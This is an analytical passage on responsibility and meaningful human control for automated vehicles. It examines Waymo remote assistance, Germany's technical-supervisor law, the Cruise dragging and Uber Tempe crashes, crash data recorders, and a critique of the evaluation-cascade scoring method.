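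In one incident, an official instruction failed to get through. Firefighters were sent to a burning building at 5:32 p.m. The city immediately messaged automated vehicle companies to avoid the area, and did so again five minutes later. But a Waymo car was blocking a street on the way, and it held up another fire crew. A dispatcher phoned the company at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

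At a public hearing in March 2026, city officials asked Waymo to connect these messages directly to its software. KQED reports that Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, would not commit to that. He accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps" that evening, which is narrower than accepting responsibility for the stops. In its January filing, the company had denied that the event raised any safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address in that proceeding.

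Waymo's staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert. With these changes, Waymo itself produces some of the information that a level C road would supply. That may be sensible, because a power cut can disable digital roadside equipment along with the traffic lights.

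California also changed its rules. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, and that local emergency officials may issue electronic orders to clear automated vehicles from an area. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* adds that a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026, but the law behind them passed in 2024, before the power cut. The provisions require companies to act on messages they could previously overlook, but still depend on working communications.

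### Should the vehicle adapt, or the road?

Waymo says it aims to design for "the world as it is, including when infrastructure fails". There is a good case for holding every company to that aim, because paint wears off and power fails, so a car that needs perfect roads will eventually encounter imperfect ones. The Delft workshop paper, *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, adds an argument from fairness. Road quality differs greatly between countries, so vehicles that need only basic infrastructure would spread the benefits more evenly. Expecting vehicles to cope with poor infrastructure also makes tracing simpler, because a company cannot blame a faded line that it should have expected.

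The same paper gives a reason for the opposite view, that better infrastructure could let road authorities exert meaningful control over automated vehicles. Authorities also know things that no camera can detect in time, such as a speed limit that starts at midnight or a fire around the corner. Making each car detect these on its own would be wasteful and sometimes dangerous.

When authorities share the task, they may receive the work without the power. Smith describes local officials as among the best informed and least empowered people in the field, and he thinks that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising automated vehicles. When San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion in 2026, citing the San Francisco power cut and asking for a local say, the Public Utilities Commission ruled that its objections fell outside the scope of the review. The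 commission approved the expansion in August, after asking Waymo for more detail on how it would protect riders during disruptions. San Francisco cannot see detailed data on where and for how long Waymo's cars stopped, because the company treats the data as confidential. An official without that information can hardly understand what the fleet may do in the next emergency, so she does not meet the tracing condition, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible as if she did.

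The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different failures. Companies should answer for how their cars behave when a marking, signal or message is missing, and authorities for passing on what only they know and repairing equipment that protects everyone. One party's failure does not reduce the other's responsibility, so Caltrans's failure to repair the attenuator does not excuse the company whose software steered a car into it.

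San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to make companies consult local agencies on the plans, disclose their stoppage data and test the plans in joint exercises. An exercise with 800 simulated cars and no working traffic lights would probably have exposed the confirmation backlog before the power cut.

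## Remote operators and fleet companies

The requests that piled up during the San Francisco power cut went to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who respond to queries from driverless cars. Companies give such staff different titles and powers, and what an operator can be responsible for depends on the job she was doing.

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle from a distance, usually by watching live video. She has operational control, much as a driver inside the vehicle would. In remote assistance, the ADS keeps driving and a person gives it information or advice. In fleet monitoring, staff track many vehicles at once and decide where to run them and when to withdraw them. A manager who suspends a service because of a storm affects far more vehicles than any driver could, although she doesn't choose the path of any of them.

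In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only advise, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Most of the companies gave similar answers.

Tesla was the exception, saying in its reply that operators may take direct control of a stuck robotaxi as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo denied having any remote drivers, but described a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. With it, a specially trained agent can make the car creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo had used the tool only in training, but an agent who used it on a real road would be very close to driving.

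### A one-word answer about a school bus

A Waymo car requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could continue alone. Software passes the request to an agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. Companies give their agents different information. Zoox's staff see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see what the car is about to do, while Motional's staff have only the exterior cameras and sensors. The agent may answer a question, approve the car's plan or suggest another path, and the ADS then determines whether and how to move. At Waymo the exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the agent can help another car.

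The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such request in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

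Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) emphasises that the ADS can reject an agent's advice. This offers protection when an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it. The protection is much weaker when the ADS sends the agent a question it could not resolve itself, because it then has little basis for rejecting the answer. In Austin, the ADS controlled the car's movement, but that movement depended on a fact the agent supplied.

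*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the question of whether the agent in this case had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this agent was in Michigan. The car was standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly explain the mistake. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no cause.

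Since the school year began, Austin's school district had been reporting Waymo cars that passed its buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. By January, then, people at the company knew more about the problem than the agent did, and they could have required a second agent to confirm any answer that would send a car past a school bus.

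### How much attention a car can get

Waymo puts the median one-way delay between car and agent at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Other companies told Markey's office that their typical delays were between 80 and 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe for remote assistance.

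At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. But the agent also has to read the request and respond, which Waymo says takes "a matter of seconds" on average. In five seconds, the car would travel almost 70 metres. Agents therefore cannot be expected to prevent a collision, and Waymo does not ask them to. Markey's office argues that every millisecond may count. That is true of remote driving, but in remote assistance the person's response time usually matters more, and the companies disclosed less about it.

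Waymo withheld its ratio of vehicles to operators as confidential in a letter that gives both numbers. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Some of those cars would have been parked or charging, so trips may be a better measure. Waymo's 400,000 trips a week come to about 34 an hour for each agent on duty.

Whether this is a heavy load depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. If each request took 30 seconds, Waymo's agents could handle up to three or four per trip, so the same staffing could provide very different amounts of help. In his original letter to the companies, Markey cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who claimed in 2021 to have intervened about 30 times a day, but that claim is too old to describe the present service. Waymo says its cars resolve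 the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Motional disclosed only what its requests are about. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and about 6% in 2026.

Working conditions also vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, and an agent who makes a mistake loses her certification until she has retrained. Timing agents encourages them to answer quickly, which is a poor incentive when the question concerns children boarding a bus.

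No federal rules cover any of this. In March 2026 Senator Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. His office also promised a bill on operators' location, qualifications and delay.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow level 4 vehicles in approved areas. Every such vehicle must have a technical supervisor, whom the Act defines as a natural person. (Britain's law puts comparable duties on a licensed company.) A 2022 ordinance required the supervisor to have a driving licence, training on the vehicle, and a degree or state technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering.

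The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle comes up behind a broken-down lorry and could pass only by crossing a solid line, it must first bring itself to a safe stop, which the Act calls a minimal-risk state. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. She may release the manoeuvre only if she can assess the situation from the data and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.

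If the automation cannot handle the situation for some other reason, she can specify a manoeuvre herself. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre without her steering, but if doing so would endanger people, it must not carry it out and must stop safely instead. She can also deactivate the vehicle at any time, and must do so immediately when its systems indicate the need. If the vehicle has entered a minimal-risk state, she must contact the passengers and take whatever steps road safety requires.

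Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 and permits it on public roads for a five-year trial period. A person who steers from a control station counts as the vehicle's driver and is responsible for how she steers. A technical supervisor is instead responsible for deciding whether to approve a manoeuvre or switch the vehicle off.

### Nine seconds in San Francisco

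On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that it and its owner, General Motors, had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

The woman had crossed against the signal and paused in the lane next to the taxi's. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the taxi's path, and its driver fled. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the taxi touched her.

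| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane; only braking by this moment could have avoided contact |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her at up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | It detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and begins an immediate stop |
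| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either, but noted that an attentive one would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. The taxi instead dragged the woman as it tried to pull over. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified a frontal collision as a side one. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the taxi was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a labelling error in its map kept it from registering this.

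The links that failed during the event were therefore the collision detection, the map, and a design that let a car start moving again after a collision before anyone had checked underneath it. Cruise's remote assistants, who worked in Arizona, could do little about any of these. In notes from a later internal review, one assistant recalled seeing and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the taxi was already pulling over.

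According to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, the manoeuvre was due to Remote Assistance, which had labelled the crash a minor collision. Exponent attributes it to the taxi's own classification of the crash, and the timing supports this. The taxi was moving again 1.83 seconds after the impact, which left almost no time for a person in another state to receive the video, judge it and reply. Even an operator with a stop button would have had only four seconds before the taxi began to stop by itself, and would have had to realise from the video that someone was underneath.

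### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Other links inside the company failed afterwards. Staff reached the scene within 15 minutes, and a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but no employee received a notification until 6:28. By then an engineer had used data from the Remote Assistance centre to work out, at 3:45, that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath, and had told colleagues in a group chat. After two meetings that morning, more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging. Nobody interviewed the remote assistants for another week.

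Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their taxi for the first impact. The communications team kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately, hours after senior members of the team had learned otherwise. That day, employees also briefed NHTSA, the California DMV and the mayor's office. They tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but the internet connection was poor. They never mentioned the dragging. In a fourth meeting, with the city's transport, police and fire departments, the video played properly and officials asked about it.

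NHTSA also requires a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, which omitted it. Company policy required a senior lawyer to approve the draft. She knew about the dragging and, according to a colleague's notes from that morning, regarded it as the "biggest issue candidly". The second report omitted it too. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but the DMV waited ten days for a copy and learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

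Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, partly because Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours. Later official action was harsher. In September 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order and a $1.5 million penalty over several incomplete crash reports, as Chapman (2024) reported in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. Two months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise would pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. The admission deserves more weight than the law firm's finding, because Cruise made it to prosecutors and against its own interest.

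The omission from the first report is easier to trace than the dragging, because at least one person knew the missing fact and had the job of checking the report. To trace the dragging, an investigator would have to find someone who understood before the crash that the software could mistake a frontal collision for a side one and then drive on.

After the crash, there were people at Cruise who knew of the danger and had the power to remove it. On the afternoon of 3 October, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve its ability to detect a person under a car. The chief executive and chief operating officer kept the fleet running because they thought the data did not justify a shutdown. If another Cruise taxi had dragged someone the following week, investigators could have traced it to these two executives.

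### Responsible, or only named?

A trained and identifiable operator can do things that a car cannot. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child, who reported minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. An operator is also a witness. On the night of the Cruise crash, the company's remote assistants had seen and heard things that would have helped its leaders, but nobody asked them.

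The tracing condition also requires the remote operator to understand the system and her own accountability for it. The agent in Austin probably met this condition for her own answer, if she had a clear picture, because any licensed driver knows why it matters whether a school bus is loading. But she did not decide that a single "No" would be enough to send the car past the bus, and she may not have known that it would be.

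Her employer's public position makes the second half of the condition harder to meet. Waymo insists that the ADS is responsible for all driving decisions, which implies that its agents are not. Yet an agent who makes a mistake is immediately barred from live work. If a wrong answer led to a death, she would be easy to identify and might be blamed for other people's choices about staffing, training and the wording of the question. She would then be in the same moral crumple zone as the driver who is told to supervise a car he cannot control.

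A German technical supervisor is in a better position, since the law requires her to understand the vehicle, states her duties and entitles her to the data she needs. Her responsibility for a manoeuvre she has released is therefore more than nominal. But she could not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. The Cruise taxi was pulling over by itself to reach a safe stopping place, much as a vehicle in trouble is meant to do under German law, and a supervisor would probably have become involved only once it had stopped.

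A company could give its operators more control by keeping a car in place after any collision until a person has checked the scene. That would have prevented the woman in San Francisco from being dragged, but it would also leave some cars standing in fast traffic. If many cars needed help at once, as in the power cut, they could wait there for a long time. Waymo alerts an operator when a car detects a collision, but designs the car to pull over whether or not the operator has confirmed the collision.

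## Crash records: finding out who or what was in control

Exponent could time the Cruise taxi's movements to a fraction of a second because the taxi had recorded them. Witnesses could not have given such precise timings. After a crash, the people who know most may be dead, mistaken or afraid of prosecution, and a driver who was looking elsewhere can recall little of what happened.

### Two kinds of recorder

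An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of data around a crash, typically the car's speed, brake and accelerator use, the force of the impact, and the status of the seat belts and airbags. It can show that nobody pressed the brake before a level 3 car hit a van, but not necessarily whether the person in the driver's seat was supposed to be driving.

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records who or what had the task of driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, requires the DSSAD to log each activation and deactivation, each take-over request, and each time the driver overrides the automation. It also logs emergency manoeuvres and serious faults. After a crash, the log might read:

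- 17:04:10, take-over request;
- 17:04:16, driver overrides by steering;
- 17:04:17, collision detected.

An investigator could conclude that the driver had about six seconds' notice before he responded, and could then check the EDR to see whether he also braked. The logged times need only be accurate to within a second, which is coarse at motorway speed, but the log must preserve the order of events.

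### Who has to record, and who may look

UN Regulations 160 and 169 cover event data recorders (EDRs) in cars and heavy vehicles, according to the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Vehicles approved under it must carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) and make safety-relevant data available for oversight, according to UN News (2026).

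GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that in February the experts postponed a decision on EDR requirements for automated driving systems because the requirements might overlap with the DSSAD. It also lists a proposal to make images mandatory for the seven seconds before and after a triggering event.

These regulations bind only the countries that apply them, and the United States is not one of them. US law doesn't require ordinary cars to have an EDR, but most do, and a federal rule specifies what these recorders must store. The rule long required five seconds of pre-crash data, and in December 2024 NHTSA adopted an extension to 20 seconds. The European Union has required EDRs in all new cars since July 2024. Since 2017, Germany has required cars with highly automated features to store the time and place whenever control switches between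 the driver and the automation, the car prompts the driver to take over, or the automation develops a fault.

Access to these records also differs. In the United States, EDR data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and anyone else generally needs consent, a court order or a recognised purpose such as a federal safety investigation. EU law lets national authorities use anonymised EDR data only for accident research and analysis. In Germany, an injured person who needs the stored take-over data for a legal claim can obtain them. However, the developer usually keeps the fullest records of a driverless car, in a format that outsiders need the developer's help to read, which can lead to disputes in court.

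### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes while an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, supervised from the driver's seat.

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo's recording modules each covered only 8 to 15 seconds, but Uber gave investigators sensor data and video from the whole trip. The table traces how the software treated Herzberg.

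| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
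| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, too late to steer around; the software withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
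| 0 | – | The car hits Herzberg at 63 km/h |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and made a new prediction of her path. It predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. With a stable classification, it could have used her movement to predict that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

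The engineers had worried about false alarms, so they programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car gave her no alert. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

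Rough arithmetic from the logged speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within that limit, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit Herzberg at around 56 km/h. If it had instantly braked at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the same moment, the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h.

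Volvo's own automatic braking might have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which probably favoured Volvo. However, in track tests by the British centre Thatcham Research, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

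### What Vasquez was looking at

A camera facing Vasquez recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She did so 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and ended about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

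Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log shows that she hadn't touched it for about 19 minutes. Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the drive. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports her lawyers' claim that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee. The camera footage could not confirm or rule out this account because the place where she was looking was out of view. If the lawyers were right, she was still not watching the road, but Uber would have had a larger part in the distraction.

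Video of the road was also misleading, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. When police recreated the scene under the same lighting, an officer driving slowly could see a stand-in pedestrian from 194 metres away. Requiring vehicles to record images would help investigators, but a camera can record much less than a person would have seen.

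Records contain even less information about what a person understood. The NTSB ruled out ignorance of the system as a factor because Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. That is good evidence that she knew her duties, but it cannot show how likely she thought it was that the car would fail to detect a pedestrian, after so many trips without hitting one.

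The Tempe software at least produced classifications that investigators could read. With an end-to-end network, engineers could replay the camera images and get the same steering without learning which feature of the scene caused it.

### What Uber knew

Data from the last few seconds before a crash contain almost nothing about the company. A 14-second recording like the one in the UN proposal would have covered every change in how the system classified Herzberg, but not Vasquez's earlier glances, one of which lasted 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. To assess Uber's part, the NTSB needed personnel files, training material and interviews.

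These documents show that people at Uber knew about both of the main dangers. Operators routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings. Uber's training department used motorised dummies to prepare them for this, but the company had not designed its software to expect it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company also caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

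Uber's supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars, usually only after someone reported a possible offence. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee had sat beside the operator to make notes on the car's behaviour. Uber then gave that job to the operator, which let it run more cars. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations had those duties too.

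The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state did not require an application or safety review before Uber began its tests.

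### The legal outcome

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and the courts dealt with far fewer people than its report did. Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Fortune, 2019). The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Polk (2019), announced "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She did not explain why in her short letter. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and returned the case to the first office to consider other charges.

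Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Billeaud reports that her lawyer asked for a lighter sentence because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. In fact, once she worked alone, Uber's procedures also required her to report unusual events on the tablet, though she was not doing so when the car hit Herzberg.

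### Three crashes and a control gap

In their 2020 article on gaps in control, Calvert and colleagues compared the Tempe crash with two Tesla crashes. They wrote before the NTSB's final report on Tempe was available.

| Crash | What the automation did | What the driver did | Main source of their facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, May 2016: a Tesla hit a lorry's trailer and its driver died | Autopilot did not detect the trailer | No recorded action | NHTSA's preliminary summary |
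| Tempe, March 2018 | Detected Herzberg but did not brake for her | Looked away and reacted too late | NTSB's preliminary report |
| California, May 2018: a Tesla hit a parked police car and its driver had minor injuries | Autopilot was on; cause unconfirmed | Unknown | Press reports of police statements |

In each case the automation had operational control, with the driver as its backup. But according to Calvert and colleagues, no driver or designer had meaningful human control.

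Calvert and colleagues argue that the cars failed the tracking condition because a car is morally, legally and socially expected to brake or swerve for an obstacle, and none of the three cars did so adequately. For tracing, they consider the drivers and designers separately. The drivers could understand that people might blame them, but research on inattention suggests that they could not properly appreciate what they or the car could do in an emergency. The designers knew the cars' limitations, since the companies had described them publicly, but Calvert and colleagues infer from the companies' disclaimers that the designers did not fully accept their own responsibility. Nobody therefore satisfied both halves of the tracing condition.

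They call the result a control gap, in which the car needs the driver to intervene but the driver cannot. The Tempe log shows a clear example. The software withheld braking for a full second, partly to give Vasquez time to act, and sounded no alarm until that second was over. By then nobody could have prevented the crash. But an attentive operator would have acted before the delay began, so the gap also depended on Vasquez's earlier failure to watch the road.

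Some of the article's facts are out of date or uncertain. It describes Herzberg as an anomaly that the car detected and ignored, whereas the final report shows that the software tracked her but repeatedly mispredicted her path. It also places the operator's braking before the impact instead of after it. For Florida, it lists the driver's state as unknown, although the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) was already available. The NTSB's later report on Tempe lists driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the Florida findings. The California case supports few conclusions because the article doesn't establish what either the car or the driver did.

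Calvert and colleagues extend their conclusion to automation at levels 1 to 3 in general, but the Tempe crash is an awkward example for this. They class the test car as level 2 and the law journal classes it as level 3, while the NTSB says Uber designed the system to be fully automated on its route. Vasquez was also a trained employee testing unfinished software, not a car buyer using a finished feature.

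### Can one failure disprove control?

In the platooning story, Calvert and colleagues did not count it as full control when some drivers happened to catch the right exit. That makes sense if tracking is about reliability, and they do say in the same paper that a system must be "reliably responsive" to a person's reasons. But then one failure should not be decisive either, since a driver who overlooks a cyclist once in 30 years has still been responding to cyclists all that time.

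The paper can also be read more strictly, because it requires the system to respond to "all the reasons" of the person in control. One failure would then be enough to show that the condition was not fully met, but hardly any car or human driver could meet that standard. If control is instead a matter of degree, as in Calvert and colleagues' later platooning paper, a crash is evidence of less control, and how much less depends on why it happened and how often it would recur. The 2020 article is partly consistent with this view, since it says that an accident need not indicate a loss of control, but its summary table still gives a plain "no" for tracking.

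The cause of the Tempe crash is known well enough to conclude, fairly confidently, that a design weakness explains it better than bad luck. Whenever the software reclassified a person, it discarded that person's earlier positions, so the same failure could have happened to anyone who was hard to classify from the sensor data. But the crash does not show that the car was generally unresponsive to pedestrians. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and none of the company's 37 earlier recorded crashes and incidents involved one of its cars hitting a pedestrian, though this may be partly because operators braked in time.

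The car was also responding to a human reason when it withheld braking, the engineers' wish to avoid needless emergency stops. It is more accurate to criticize Uber for giving this reason too much weight compared with a pedestrian's safety, especially after it had removed the second employee.

The argument that the designers fail the tracing condition is weaker. A disclaimer states a company's legal position, and an engineer who works there may still feel responsible. The condition also requires only that somebody be in a position to understand their responsibility. Uber's head of operations had the duties of a safety manager, and the company knew that operators used their phones. Depending on what the head of operations was told, that person may have met both parts of the condition. The NTSB's findings would then point to somebody who could have prevented the crash and didn't, which is a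 different failure from having nobody to hold responsible.

Investigators can learn more from a single crash by rerunning it with small changes, as Volvo did for its braking system. Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This helped in judging the repair, but to judge how well the original car tracked human reasons, engineers would have to rerun the original software with changes such as Herzberg walking without a bicycle or using a marked crossing. If the car stopped in those cases, its failure would be limited to people it could not classify, and investigators could ask who at Uber had known that there were such people.

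## Scoring how well control can be traced

After listing the people behind a vehicle, an investigator still has to judge how well they meet the tracing condition. In their 2019 article on the core components of driving, Calvert and colleagues proposed a scoring table for this, called the evaluation cascade. Santoni de Sio and colleagues later adopted it in their synthesis. They expect its main users to be policymakers and engineers, and say the published version is compressed and can be expanded by users.

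### How the cascade works

The rater lists everyone who might have some control over the vehicle, such as the driver, the designers and a remote operator. She then rates each of them on a six-point scale, which presumably runs from 0 to 5 because the results are out of 5. There are four aspects:

- A, operational control of the vehicle;
- B, the involvement of a human being;
- C, the person's ability to understand and use the system;
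- D, the person's understanding of their own moral responsibility for it.

The final score takes two steps:

1. For each aspect, take the highest rating that anyone received.
2. Work from A to D, carrying forward the lowest value so far. The value at D is the final score.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues justify the first step by arguing that one person doing perfectly on an aspect may be enough to guarantee control there. The second step reflects the idea that each aspect depends on the ones before it. For example, understanding a vehicle can't give anyone control of it if no human is involved with it.

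The synthesis reports one result, for a dual-mode vehicle, which a person can drive by hand or leave to the automation. The scores for A, B, C and D were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the vehicle scored 2 out of 5 overall. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes what is probably the same case, in which an inattentive driver struggles to take back control.

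The 2 for D is ambiguous. If it is the value after carrying forward, the 2 for C capped it, and the best rating for moral understanding could have been anything from 2 to 5. A regulator would want to know that rating, because training drivers to use a vehicle is a different task from persuading its designers that they are responsible for it.

Aspect A is also puzzling because the synthesis takes the highest rating from all the human agents, yet the 5 for operational control appears to come from the driving automation. If only people counted, a driverless taxi would get 0 for A and therefore 0 overall, however well its engineers understood it. That would contradict the theory, in which people can have meaningful control without operating anything. It makes more sense to treat A as a check that someone or something is operating the vehicle. C and D would then measure how well control can be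 traced, since they correspond to the two parts of the tracing condition.

### Two people with half the condition each

An invented example can show a more serious problem with the cascade. The driver of the motorway car that hit a broken-down van accepts responsibility but trusts the car to brake for anything, while the car's designer knows its limits but leaves the responsibility to the driver. Suppose the highest ratings for A and B are both 5.

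| Aspect | Driver | Designer | Highest rating | Lowest value so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, operational control | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| B, human involvement | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| C, understanding and using the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D, understanding moral responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The cascade gives this car 5 out of 5, although nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition.

Reversing the order of the calculation solves the problem. The rater first takes the lower of each person's ratings for C and D, which is 1 for the driver and 1 for the designer. She then takes the best person's result, which is also 1. If C and D stand for one person's ratings, and A and B for the highest ratings on those aspects, the two rules are:

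- cascade = min(A, B, highest C, highest D)
- person-first rule = min(A, B, highest value of min(C, D) for any one person)

The person-first rule fits the definition of tracing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that there must be at least one agent who "possesses both sufficient technical expertise and moral awareness". Because one person must have both, the rater has to combine each person's two ratings before comparing people. If one of two friends leaving a party has a driving licence but is drunk, and the other is sober but has never learnt to drive, neither is fit to drive home, even though together they have everything a driver needs.

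The person-first score can never be higher than the cascade's, because a person's lower rating cannot exceed the highest rating anyone got on either aspect. So when the cascade is wrong, it always makes control look easier to trace than it is. The dual-mode vehicle would get at most 2 under the person-first rule, and less if nobody who got 2 for C also got at least 2 for D.

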